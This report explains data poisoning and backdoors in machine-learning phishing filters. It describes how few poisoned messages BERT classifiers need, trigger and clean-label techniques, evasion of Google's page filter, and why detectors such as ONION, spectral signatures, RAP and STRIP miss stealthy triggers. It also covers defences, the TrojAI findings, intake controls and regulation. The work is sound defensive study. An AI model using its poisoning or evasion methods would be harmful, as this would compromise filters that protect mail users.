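When training and test data share a source, a filter's scores can be inflated even if nobody has poisoned the data. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and legitimate Enron mail from 1997 to mid-2001. The best model had an F1 of 99.49% on test messages from the same periods, but 84.39% on later ones. Its precision dropped from 99.62% to 77.16%, so nearly a quarter of its alarms on the later messages were false. Some of the later phishing came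 from another collection, so age may not explain the whole loss. All the legitimate mail in both tests came from Enron, so the model could do even worse on a modern company's mail.

Testing on independent mail avoids these errors, but detecting a backdoor also requires a second test with the trigger added. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which used images, the researchers could run such a test because they had chosen the trigger. The company would first have to identify the trigger.

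### Whether large and varied data protects a commercial filter

In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied the filter that Google built to recognise phishing pages in Chrome. They believe that poisoning such a filter would be very difficult because its training data is huge and comes from diverse sources, but they did not test this.

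Later experiments weaken the argument that a large dataset protects a filter against backdoors, though size is much better protection against availability attacks. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples usually matters more than their share of the data. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that fewer than 300 falsely labelled examples gave a backdoor a 100% success rate in BERT classifiers on each of three datasets. One of these datasets had 392,702 training examples, so 300 would be less than 0.08% of it.

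Using varied sources limits how much of the training data one outsider can change, but a backdoor may need only one weak source. Suppose a provider trains on ten million examples drawn equally from 100 sources. An attacker who planted 250 poisoned examples in one source would alter 0.25% of that source and 0.0025% of the total.

Other features of Google's filter may protect it better. Lei and colleagues describe a logistic regression model with 2,130 rules based on 995 features, such as the words on a page and the addresses it links to. A trigger has no effect on such a model unless it changes one of those features, whereas BERT processes the text itself and can learn unusual combinations of words. Google also retrained the filter every day on samples from the previous three months, so poisoned samples would eventually drop out unless the attacker kept adding more. But daily retraining also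 gives attackers frequent opportunities to poison the filter. Google may have changed the filter since 2020.

Bursztein described spammers who targeted Gmail despite its size. Lei and colleagues may still be right about Google's page filter, but probably more because of its design and Google's control over the labels than because of the amount of data. Their argument gives little reassurance about the invented company's filter, since one uploader supplied 80% of the training messages and their labels.

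### Poisoning the filter or rewording the message

A phisher who wants to get past a filter can usually change the message, which takes effect immediately. To poison the training data, the attacker has to get examples into the dataset and hope nobody removes them before the company retrains the filter. The attacker may not learn whether the backdoor works until the campaign begins.

Lei and colleagues had far more success with evasion than they expected anyone to have with poisoning. They altered 305 phishing pages without changing how the pages looked or worked, and all of them got past Google's filter. Producing each altered page took less than a second on average. The altered pages also evaded a Bitdefender product in up to 81.25% of cases. The attack on Google's filter assumed unlimited attempts and access to its numerical score, which not every phisher would have.

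Results for email text vary more. Kulal and colleagues used programs that misspelled words or replaced letters with similar-looking characters. The programs got 6% to 97% of the emails that a classifier had caught past it, depending on the method and the classifier. They had full access to the classifiers, and the most effective ones often changed a large share of the words, which a recipient might notice.

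At these rates, rewording would get between about 40 and 485 of the hypothetical campaign's 500 messages past a clean filter, while the backdoor would get 475 through. Poisoning is therefore not clearly more effective than rewording, even if the attacker succeeds in planting the backdoor.

Tang and Li tried a method that needs less knowledge of the filter. They used a different, simpler classifier to find words typical of legitimate mail, then inserted those words into spam as a list or in a sentence. In the Enron test, GPT-2 and BERT missed about 1% of spam before any words were added. They missed all of it when the words were added at the very beginning, 33–50% when they were added after the first sentence, and 2–5% when they were added at the end. Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to language models using earlier text to interpret what follows, but their filters processed at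 most 32 tokens of each message. The added words probably left little or no room for the spam itself, so a filter that processes whole emails might not fail in the same way.

Rewording is better for most phishers because it takes less effort and they can reword again whenever a message stops working. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who plans many campaigns against the same filter and can't test messages on it beforehand. It may also appeal to someone who already controls part of the training data, such as the hub uploader. That person could add the 250 examples with almost no extra effort and then use the same trigger in every message, provided the backdoor survived later retraining.

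### What other checks still catch

A backdoor in the text classifier does not change the results of separate checks, such as sender authentication. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, and DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature that the receiving server can verify. A third standard, DMARC, compares the domain verified by either method with the sender address the recipient sees. If the attacker forges the exact address of the company's payroll provider, these checks can expose the message even if the classifier passes it.

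Email authentication checks don't help if the attacker registers a similar-looking domain and sets up authentication for it, because the mail really does come from that domain. Mail from a hacked account at a payroll provider would also pass.

Link checks, such as a simple comparison of the sender's domain with the link's domain, can catch some of these messages. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a study of email assistants based on language models, found that a mismatch was a strong sign of ordinary mass phishing. But when attackers registered a domain that matched the link, the assistants that relied on this comparison lost up to half their recall. The comparison is therefore weakest against attackers who prepare carefully, as someone planting a backdoor probably would.

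Another check, used by Lei and colleagues in their tool Pelican, compares the linked page with recently discovered phishing pages. Pelican recognised all 915 altered pages they tested. They warn that it is weak against pages an attacker designs from scratch, since it has no earlier version to compare them with.

If other checks stopped half of the phishing that the classifier missed, about 330 messages a day would still reach inboxes during the backdoored campaign, compared with 100 before it. The checks would reduce the damage only if they could block a message on their own. If the company fed the checks' results into a single model trained on the poisoned messages, that model could learn to give the trigger more weight than a failed sender check or a suspicious link.

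## Screening the data and testing the trained model

The invented company can check its 50,000 messages for poison before training and check the filter afterwards. A sensible order is to remove duplicates, compare the sources, look for words that are too strongly associated with one label, relabel a random sample, train the filter, and then test it for hidden rules. The steps that take the least work come first because they reduce the number of messages someone has to read.

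### Duplicates and disagreements between sources

A program can find exact duplicates by converting every message to lower case, collapsing the spaces and comparing hashes. For near-duplicates, it can compare the five-word sequences in two messages, A and B:

similarity = sequences in both A and B ÷ sequences in A or B or both

If the company keeps only one message from each group with a similarity above 0.8, 50 poisoned copies of one template leave one message in the data, far fewer than any of the backdoors described earlier needed. An attacker can avoid this by writing 50 different messages that share only the trigger.

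Near-duplicate messages with opposite labels are worth reading first. An attacker who copies a phishing message from a public collection, adds a trigger and changes the label may leave the original in the same file, still labelled phishing. Labelling mistakes also produce such pairs, but they don't explain why the same extra phrase appears in one message of every pair.

The company can train a quick classifier on two of its three sources and use it to predict the labels in the third. Messages whose labels differ from the predictions go on the reading list. The classifier can't have learned a trigger that occurs only in the third source, so it should still recognise phishing that contains the trigger. It will also disagree with many correct labels, because filters do worse on unfamiliar collections even without an attacker.

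Spreading the poison over several sources weakens this check. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, show a similar gap in the software around a finished model, though they don't poison training data. They altered a wrapper, the script that builds prompts and processes answers, and its settings file. The hidden behaviour appeared only when the two files matched, and inspecting either file alone did not expose it. They tested this with 15 models.

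The analogy is not evidence about datasets, but the same reasoning applies. If 25 staff reports and 25 social media posts contain the same trigger, each group may go unnoticed in its own source. The company should therefore run the next check on the merged file as well as on each source.

### Words that go with only one label

In a file with equal numbers of both labels, a word that occurs in n messages, k of them labelled legitimate, gets this score:

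z = (2k − n) ÷ √n

The z-score measures how far a word is from an even split between legitimate and phishing messages, in standard deviations. A trigger in 50 messages, all labelled legitimate, scores 7.1, which almost never happens by chance. But a supplier's name that occurs in 400 legitimate messages and no phishing messages scores 20, so it would rank above the trigger.

The company can shorten the list by checking whether the messages would look like phishing without the word. *WeDef* (2022) describes an earlier method, BFClass, that does this. A language model picks out possible trigger words, and the method keeps those associated with a particular label. It then deletes each word from the training messages that contain it and compares the poisoned model's outputs before and after. If deleting a word changes the output to phishing for 50 messages labelled legitimate, the word is probably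 a trigger. Most genuine invoices would still look legitimate without the supplier's name.

This search finds nothing useful if the trigger is a tone or a sentence structure. It also misses Wallace and colleagues' concealed examples, which do not contain the phrase that later causes the error.

### Reading a random sample

If a share p of the messages is poisoned, the probability that a random sample of n messages contains at least one poisoned message is:

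P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 poisoned messages in 50,000, p is 0.001. The odds improve if the company can guess where the poison is.

| Where the company reads | Messages there | Chance of finding poison in 500 | Messages to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 50,000 | 39% | About 3,000 |
| Messages labelled legitimate, if all the poison has that label | 25,000 | 63% | About 1,500 |
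| Staff reports, if all the poison is there | 6,000 | 98% | About 360 |

Reading a sample of 3,000 messages would take one person about 19 hours at the pace of participants in the NEST-Phish study. If the dataset contained 25 poisoned messages, which were enough for a backdoor in Lelle's experiment, the sample would include none of them about 22% of the time.

The formula holds only if the reader recognises every poisoned message. If readers miss a quarter of them, as the NEST-Phish participants did with phishing messages, they would need to read about 4,000 messages for a 95% chance of finding one. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct, so relabelling the whole file might find nothing.

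A reader will also find wrong labels that have nothing to do with an attack. At the 4.5% disagreement rate from the first section, a sample of 500 would contain about 22 disputable labels and, on average, half a poisoned message. The reader should therefore note what the wrongly labelled messages have in common, such as a phrase or an uploader. A suspicious message is most useful as a starting point for searching the other 49,500 messages.

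### Removing out-of-place words with ONION

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a defence that looks for words that don't fit their surroundings. It uses perplexity, the measure of how hard a text is to predict. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), ONION first computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole text with a language model, usually GPT-2. It then removes one word at a time and computes the perplexity pᵢ of the rest. Each word gets a suspicion score:

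fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

In a made-up example, a message has a perplexity of 120. Removing an ordinary word lowers it to 118, for a score of 2, while removing a planted word lowers it to 45, for a score of 75. ONION deletes every word with a score above a threshold, and the classifier then classifies the remaining text. The company could apply it to incoming mail or use the scores to find suspicious training messages.

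ONION works much better against inserted words than against other triggers. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that ONION reduced the success of two insertion attacks by more than 47% on average, with little effect on clean accuracy, but reduced the success of an attack that used sentence structure by only 6.43%. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), attacks that used an emotional style still succeeded at least 98.25% of the time on a news dataset after ONION, while another attack's success rate fell to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model.

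ONION also has no planted word to remove in attacks such as the one in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021). It would not help much against a trigger made of ordinary words in a natural place, such as a payroll provider's name. Order numbers and foreign names in business mail are hard to predict too, so ONION may delete them and remove information the filter needs.

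Ranking whole messages by perplexity takes less work but is weak. Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 film-review sentences with GPT-2 and read from the top. After 622 sentences, about 9% of the data, they had found 18 of the 50 concealed poison examples, compared with the four or five that random reading would have found. Many genuine reviews were complicated enough to rank above the poison. Reading 9% of the company's file would mean reading about 4,500 messages.

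### Outliers in the model's internal representations

Before a classifier chooses a label, it turns the message into a list of numbers, its internal representation. Poisoned messages may look ordinary to a reader but have unusual representations, because the model has learned to react to their trigger. The spectral signatures method uses this to rank the training messages:

1. Train a filter on the suspect file and record the representation h of every message.
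2. Take all messages with one label and compute their average representation, μ.
3. Find the direction v along which the messages differ most from that average.
4. Give each message the score ((h − μ) · v)², which is high if it lies far out in that direction.
5. Remove the messages with the highest scores and train again.

The method depends on the poison causing much of the variation. If a share ε of the messages lies d standard deviations from the rest, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. If 5% of a label's messages are poisoned, d must be about 4.6 for the poison to add as much variance as the ordinary messages do. Fifty poisoned messages among the 25,000 messages labelled legitimate make up 0.2%, so d would have to be about 22. Differences between old Enron mail and recent staff reports could easily cause more variation than so little poison.

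Published results may overstate how well a defence works against a small attack. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) follows earlier studies in poisoning 5% of the data for word and sentence triggers and 20% for sentence-structure triggers. In the company's file, those rates would mean 2,500 and 10,000 poisoned messages, and a defence that detects attacks of that size may still miss one that uses only 50.

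An attacker can also design poisoned examples to resemble clean ones. "Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models" tested the spectral signatures defence on models that process computer code. The defence reduced the success of older attacks to 10.47% and 12.06%, but an attack that adapted its trigger to each piece of code still succeeded 77.05% and 92.98% of the time. Code is more regular than email, so the exact rates may not apply to email.

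A related approach clusters the representations and treats the smaller cluster as poison. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one version. In the company's file, the smaller cluster might simply be the 4,000 social media posts.

### Ranking by loss or influence

Falsely labelled messages usually have a high loss early in training, because the model has learned what phishing looks like but not yet the exceptions. The company can pause after the first pass through the data, sort the messages by loss and read those with the highest. If it waits until training ends, the ranking may miss the backdoor, because messages with the trigger will have a low loss by then, while wrong labels without a pattern take longer to learn.

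A common refinement is to split the file into five parts and compute the loss on each part with a model trained on the other four. This doesn't reliably catch a backdoor. If the 50 poisoned messages are spread evenly, each model trains on 40 of them, which may be enough to learn the trigger and give the other ten a low loss. Holding out a whole source works better, provided the poison came from that source alone. Clean-label poison may have a low loss however the data is split.

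Influence ranking starts from a message that the filter got wrong and asks which training messages contributed most to the error. A simple version compares gradients, which describe how each message would change the model's parameters:

influence of z on t ≈ η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(t)

Here z is a training message, t is the phishing message that got through, paired with the filter's wrong label, and η is the learning rate. The result is large when training on z would make the filter more confident in that wrong label. Brazilek and colleagues used influence ranking successfully on Wikipedia edits, but those edits made up half their data, so finding them was much easier than finding 50 messages in 50,000.

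Wallace and colleagues tried a simpler ranking, which ordered training examples by how close their internal representations were to those of test sentences containing the trigger phrase. They found 42 of the 50 concealed examples, but only after reading 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the data. At that rate, the company would have to read about 11,000 messages.

Both rankings need an example of the failure, so they are more useful after a suspicious message has got past the filter than before the first training run. Genuine payroll notices may also rank above the poisoned examples if the attacker imitated them closely.

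### Testing the trained filter for hidden rules

Ordinary test messages don't contain the trigger, so the company has to try possible triggers itself. *WeDef* describes a label-flip test from Kurita and colleagues that inserts one word into 100 clean samples and counts the errors. If more than 90% of the outputs are wrong, the test treats the word as a trigger. To test a phishing filter, the 100 samples should be phishing messages that the filter normally catches.

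Testing 30,000 words this way takes 3 million classifications, or three days' work for a filter that handles a million messages a day. Testing every ordered pair of words would take 90 billion classifications. The company can reduce the number by testing only words and phrases from its earlier searches, but it would miss anything those searches missed.

A word that changes the filter's output may be a shortcut learned from unpoisoned data, such as a word from the footers in merged email collections, rather than a planted trigger. To check, the company can repeat the test on a filter trained without the suspect source. If the word changes that filter's output too, the source probably isn't the cause.

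Other tests check each incoming message for signs of a trigger. RAP adds a word chosen to lower the model's confidence in clean messages. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), the added word has much less effect when a trigger is present. STRIP mixes an input with others and checks whether the output stays suspiciously stable.

RAP and STRIP both did poorly in *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), which proposes a rival defence. In one test on film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, RAP caught 8.3% of the triggered inputs and STRIP caught 0.1%. Even when the trigger was an inserted word, RAP caught only 2.9% and STRIP 13.6%.

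The company could also translate a message into another language and back, which may destroy a trigger while keeping the meaning. If the filter's output changed, that would be a reason to read the message. Unlike ONION, translation can alter sentence structure as well as single words. "Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger" nevertheless claims that its attack withstands defences aimed at whole sentences.

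### Voting among 100 filters

Partition voting limits the effect of poisoned messages without detecting them. The company hashes each training message's text to assign it to one of 100 parts, then trains a separate filter on each part, which holds about 500 messages. The filters vote on each new message, and the label with the most votes wins. Adding or deleting one training message changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote, provided the training procedure is fixed in advance, including any random choices.

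If 80 filters vote "phishing" and 20 vote "legitimate", 30 changed votes produce a 50–50 tie. The result therefore survives 30 added or deleted messages if ties go to "phishing", or 29 if they go to "legitimate". In general, with a majority of A votes against B, the result survives r changes as long as:

r ≤ (A − B) ÷ 2, or r < (A − B) ÷ 2 if ties go the other way

Editing a message's text can count as two changes, because the new text may belong in a different part. Changing only the label counts as one.

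The guarantee holds for any trigger, including a style or a sentence structure, and for clean-label poison. But even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee covers only 50 changes, so it does not cover an attacker with 250 messages.

In practice, the vote may withstand more. A hash would scatter 50 poisoned messages over about 40 parts, usually one to a part. In Lelle's experiment, even ten poisoned examples were too few to create a working backdoor, so one would probably do very little. An attacker who knows the hash could concentrate the poison in 51 parts, but would need 1,275 messages to put 25 in each.

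The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each filter learns from only 1% of the data. Lelle's classifier did well on clean inputs after training on about as many examples as one part contains, which suggests that a pretrained model can learn a security task from that few examples. The company would still have to measure the drop in accuracy on its own mail. With 1,000 parts, a unanimous vote would survive 500 changes, but each filter would have only 50 messages to learn from and the votes would probably be closer. Running 100 filters on a million messages a day would also require 100 million classifications a day.

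The guarantee does not cover the pretrained language model. If all 100 filters start from the same backdoored model, one trigger could change every vote.

TextGuard, a published version for text, divides the words instead of the messages. A hash assigns each word to a group, and each classifier trains on and reads only the words in its group. A one-word trigger therefore reaches only one classifier, however many poisoned messages contain it. The other classifiers still train on the false labels, but without the trigger. The guarantee applies to triggers with a limited number of words, so it offers less against a trigger that runs through the whole text. Accuracy can suffer because each classifier reads only part of a message, such as "account" without "verify" or "suspended".

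### What the TrojAI programme concluded

The US government's TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models, because many organisations use models whose training data they cannot see. Finding poisoned examples in a dataset was outside its initial scope. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the programme's results.

The programme settled on two main ways of finding backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor are harder to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the output. For a phishing filter, it would search for words that cause the model to label many different phishing messages "legitimate". It needs much more computing power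 but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

This kind of search may find a trigger that the attacker never used. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) built working substitutes for the original triggers in image classifiers without seeing those triggers or the training data. If the same happens with text, the company could prove that its filter has a weakness but find no message containing the recovered words in its training file.

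Clean models caused false alarms in TrojAI because they had learned shortcuts from unpoisoned data, and those shortcuts behaved like backdoors. Detectors often overfit the models they were trained on and did worse on other kinds. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

Some detectors also failed on less reliable backdoors. Reese and colleagues measured detectors with ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In a competition on large language models, four detectors scored 1.0 when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst score was close to 0.5. Weaker backdoors aren't always harder to find, since the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05 in an earlier competition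 on question answering.

According to the report's summary, traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models. The perfect scores are consistent with this because those competition models had fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. A real attacker could use a topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

DistilBERT is far smaller than those models, which should make a search easier. But Reese and colleagues also found that oversized networks doing simple tasks offer more room to hide a backdoor, and sorting mail into two classes is a simple task. The company would need both clean and deliberately backdoored reference filters to calibrate a detector. A clean result would be only modest evidence that the filter has no backdoor. If the detector did find one, repairing the model might not remove it completely.

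### What a proof of detection covers

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues argue in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) that poison strong enough to work must leave a detectable difference. Their test compares a model trained on data known to be clean with one trained on the suspect data. For each input, it lists the labels that meet a plausibility threshold ε under each model. If the two lists have no label in common, the test flags the input as poisoned.

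For a phishing filter, this would happen if the clean model accepted only "phishing" and the suspect model only "legitimate". If the two datasets were independent and each was exchangeable, meaning that the order of its examples carried no information, the probability of such a conflict would be at most:

1 − (1 − ε)²

With ε = 0.05, the limit is 9.75%. Under the theorem, an effective attack forces this otherwise rare conflict. The theorem defines "effective" by how strongly the attack changes which labels are plausible under the models, so it does not cover an attack that only slightly shifts a model's confidence.

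The experiments used photographs (CIFAR10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), not text. These are the results with ε = 0.05:

| Images and poison rate | Attack success | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR10, 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| GTSRB, 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB, 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |

The test also caught 91% of the poisoned cases in a clean-label attack that altered 1.1% of the photographs, and it flagged 3% of the clean cases. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials.

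A rate of 0.1% matches the company's 50 messages in 50,000, but the comparison makes the attack look stronger than it is. Esfandiari and colleagues describe poisoning a new random selection of images in each pass through the data, with 200 passes for CIFAR10, so far more than 0.1% of the images may have carried the trigger at some point. An uploader who plants 50 messages in a fixed file can't change which messages are poisoned from one pass to the next.

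The need for clean data is a bigger obstacle. The company could use the sample of its own mail that its annotators have labelled, but Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data the test needs. The sample would also differ from the hub's old mail for harmless reasons, so the test could find many conflicts even if nothing was poisoned. The researchers' formal definition covers attackers who alter existing examples and leaves those who add new ones to later work. False staff reports and planted social media posts add new examples, so the definition does not cover them.

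## Controlling intake and recovering after poison is found

No screening method would reliably find 50 poisoned messages among the invented company's 50,000, so the company also needs rules for what enters the training file and records that let it remove poison it discovers later.

### An intake procedure

| Control | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A named approver for each source | A colleague's unchecked download of a look-alike dataset | Poison the approver doesn't notice |
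| A stored and hashed copy | Changes that the uploader or an intruder makes after approval | Poison already in the file at approval |
| A source and date on every example | Nothing directly, but the company can later remove everything from one source | All poison, until someone finds it |
| A waiting period for user-generated text | Posts and edits that moderators or other users soon remove | Plausible text that nobody objects to |
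| A cap on each source or account | One contributor's attempt to outweigh the clean data | A backdoor that needs only a few dozen examples, or an attacker with many accounts |
| A test set from the company's own mail | High scores that come from testing on the poisoned download | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test set |

The approver should approve a specific commit hash, not a dataset name. The company should keep the hash in a different system from the data, so that an intruder who alters the messages can't also replace the hash.

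Removing duplicates can erase part of the record of where a message came from. If the same message appears in the hub dataset and in a staff report, and the program keeps one copy, that copy should list both sources. If it lists only the hub, deleting the hub dataset later would also delete a message the company's own staff reported. If it lists only the staff report, a search for hub messages would miss it.

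The company could save each social media post when it appears, check it again after 30 days, and use the saved text only if the post is still there unchanged. The filter would then learn about new kinds of phishing a month late. The company can partly make up for this delay by immediately blocking newly reported senders and links, which requires no training.

A cap on the hub dataset costs a lot of data. The other two sources supply 10,000 messages, so if no uploader may supply more than a share c of the training file, the most the company can take from the hub is:

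10,000 × c ÷ (1 − c)

A cap of 20% would limit the uploader to 2,500 messages and shrink the training file from 50,000 messages to 12,500. The uploader could still plant the 50 messages that might be enough for a backdoor, so a cap on a large source mainly defends against availability attacks. Limiting each individual account to a few messages also hinders a backdoor, but it discards honest people's reports, as in the example with 120 false reports.

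The trusted test set needs the same protection as the training data. Annotators should build it by labeling the company's own mail, and nobody should train on it.

### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025, NSA issued guidance written with help from the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It tells organisations to check third-party data before importing it, sign it digitally on arrival, and keep it in a database that allows additions but, where feasible, no overwriting. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they should abort the run and look for changes. They should also strongly consider requiring the provider to certify formally that the data contains no known compromised material.

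NSA is warier of web-crawled data, because no trusted curator has reviewed it and there is no original version to hash. It suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, and advises organisations without the resources for due diligence not to use such data for now. For phishing emails, though, agreement between sources is weak evidence, because public collections copy from one another. The MIT researcher's inquiry, which somebody had mislabelled as phishing, could appear in several datasets that all copied it from the same source.

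A small team can follow many of these recommendations with ordinary tools. It can hash each download, store a copy that nobody can overwrite, save every correction as a new version, and have the training script stop if the hash doesn't match. Certification is less realistic, because an anonymous uploader has little reason to provide a certificate, and it would cover only problems the uploader knew about. NSA also recommends quantum-resistant signatures and secure enclaves, which are isolated areas for processing data. Its intended readers include defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and a company with one phishing filter can put the simpler measures in place first.

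Some of NSA's advice fits backdoors poorly. NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues give little reason to expect this to work against a backdoor. NSA also says abrupt changes in a model's performance point to an attack and gradual ones to ordinary drift, but a backdoor may cause neither.

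Later guidance adds to the 2025 document and still refers readers to it. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the British centre and NSA. It covers the whole supply chain of an AI system and links the risks to the NIST catalogue of attacks. The change list in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) shows that the advice to quarantine and test outside data was new in March.

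Quarantine means keeping the data on an isolated machine until it passes basic checks, which limits the damage if a file contains malicious code. NCSC-NZ also recommends automated tests for poisoning at this stage, but small attacks easily escape detection, so the approver shouldn't treat a pass as proof that the data is clean. Its advice to keep a registry of tested and approved model versions is more dependable, because the company can return to one of them after an attack. NCSC-NZ also warns that comparing a model's results with reference data is worthless if someone has poisoned the reference data too.

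### Provenance that a program can read

A dataset card is written for people, while Croissant, a metadata format from the industry group MLCommons, lists a dataset's files, fields and other details in a form that programs can read. The company's import script could use it to check that a download has the expected columns. A hub can generate a Croissant file automatically from an upload, so the file's presence doesn't mean that the uploader checked the labels.

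An AI bill of materials describes a whole system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary list of what one should contain, including ten fields for each dataset. For the hub dataset, the company would enter the hash, the web address, the licence, and any earlier dataset the uploader derived it from. The provenance field covers who created the data and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. The list also includes fields for each model, such as the earlier model it is based on, so the company could record the origin of its pretrained language model in the same document.

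These entries describe whole datasets, so the company still needs to record the source of each message if it wants to be able to remove one account's reports. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also says a bill of materials is not enough by itself and should feed into other security tools, such as vulnerability scanners. For poisoning, this would help only if someone published a warning about a particular dataset. The company could then search its records for that dataset's hash.

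A publisher can also sign a whole dataset with a private key, as some authors do with their commits on Hugging Face. The signature would expose a look-alike from another publisher, or rows added by an intruder who had stolen a write token but not the signing key. It would not expose 250 fake payroll notices that the publisher had added before signing, because it verifies only who published the data, not whether the labels are correct.

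It is hard to tell how widely people use any of these. The G7 document gives no figures, and a count of Croissant files would include files that hubs generated automatically. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) argued that no complete system for tracking data provenance existed, and that calls for better documentation had led to uneven adoption. They found the gaps were worst in collections that merge hundreds of datasets.

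Cesarano and Monperrus point out that even with complete records, nobody can confirm by comparing hashes that a model came from the data listed for it, because two training runs on the same data do not produce exactly the same model. They add that existing formats for signed build records, such as SLSA and in-toto, can't represent a model with several parents from different organisations. For the company's own filter, data versioning programs such as DVC and lakeFS are more useful. They save a fixed snapshot of a dataset, and the company can then record in each training run's log which snapshot it used.

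### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate training data or pretrained components. The article requires solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't prescribe a particular method.

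It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A phishing filter that retrains on mail it has sorted itself would have this problem.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The original deadlines were in August 2026 and August 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

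An ordinary mail filter probably isn't a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Annex III of the Act covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure is the closest match, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the test is whether a system directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. The Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. *Email Spam Filter*, an unofficial walkthrough of the Act, also places spam filters in the lowest risk category.

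Annex I is less clear-cut. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines name AI used for cybersecurity as potentially within the scope of Annex I. But the system would have to be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product or system would have to need an outside assessment. An office mail filter is neither a regulated product nor a safety component of one. The company's position could change if it reused the classifier to sort job applications, which is an Annex III use. The Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026, so the company should check the final wording.

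### Recovering after three retrainings

Suppose the company trained a filter in February using only staff reports and social media posts. It then added the hub dataset and retrained on 15 March, 15 April and 15 May, deploying each new filter the same day. On 1 June, an annotator finds 250 fake payroll notices in the hub dataset, all labelled legitimate and containing the same odd phrase.

The company can tell from its training logs which filters are affected. The March filter used the commit that the company had reviewed on 1 March. The April and May filters used a later commit, which someone had approved without reading the changes. Comparing the two commits shows that all 250 notices arrived with that update. The March filter is still suspect, because the same uploader supplied 80% of its training messages. Without the logs, the company would have to treat every filter since February as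 backdoored and might overlook other models that colleagues had trained on the same file. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a larger case, in which researchers found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images, and nobody could list all the image generators derived from it.

The company should also look for labels that the April filter influenced. If annotators saw its verdicts while checking staff reports, some messages from the attacker's campaign may have entered the May training file as "legitimate". These messages would be recorded as coming from staff reports, so deleting the hub dataset would not remove them.

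#### Rolling back

The February filter is the safest to return to, but it is less accurate. In this example, it catches 95% of phishing, with or without the trigger, and wrongly blocks 0.2% of legitimate mail. As before, the company receives 10,000 phishing messages a day, 500 of them from the attacker's campaign.

| Filter in use | Ordinary phishing missed | Campaign messages missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
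|---|---|---|---|
| May, with the backdoor | 190 | 475 | 990 |
| February | 475 | 25 | 1,980 |
| Both, blocking whatever either one flags | At most 190 | At most 25 | At most 2,970 |

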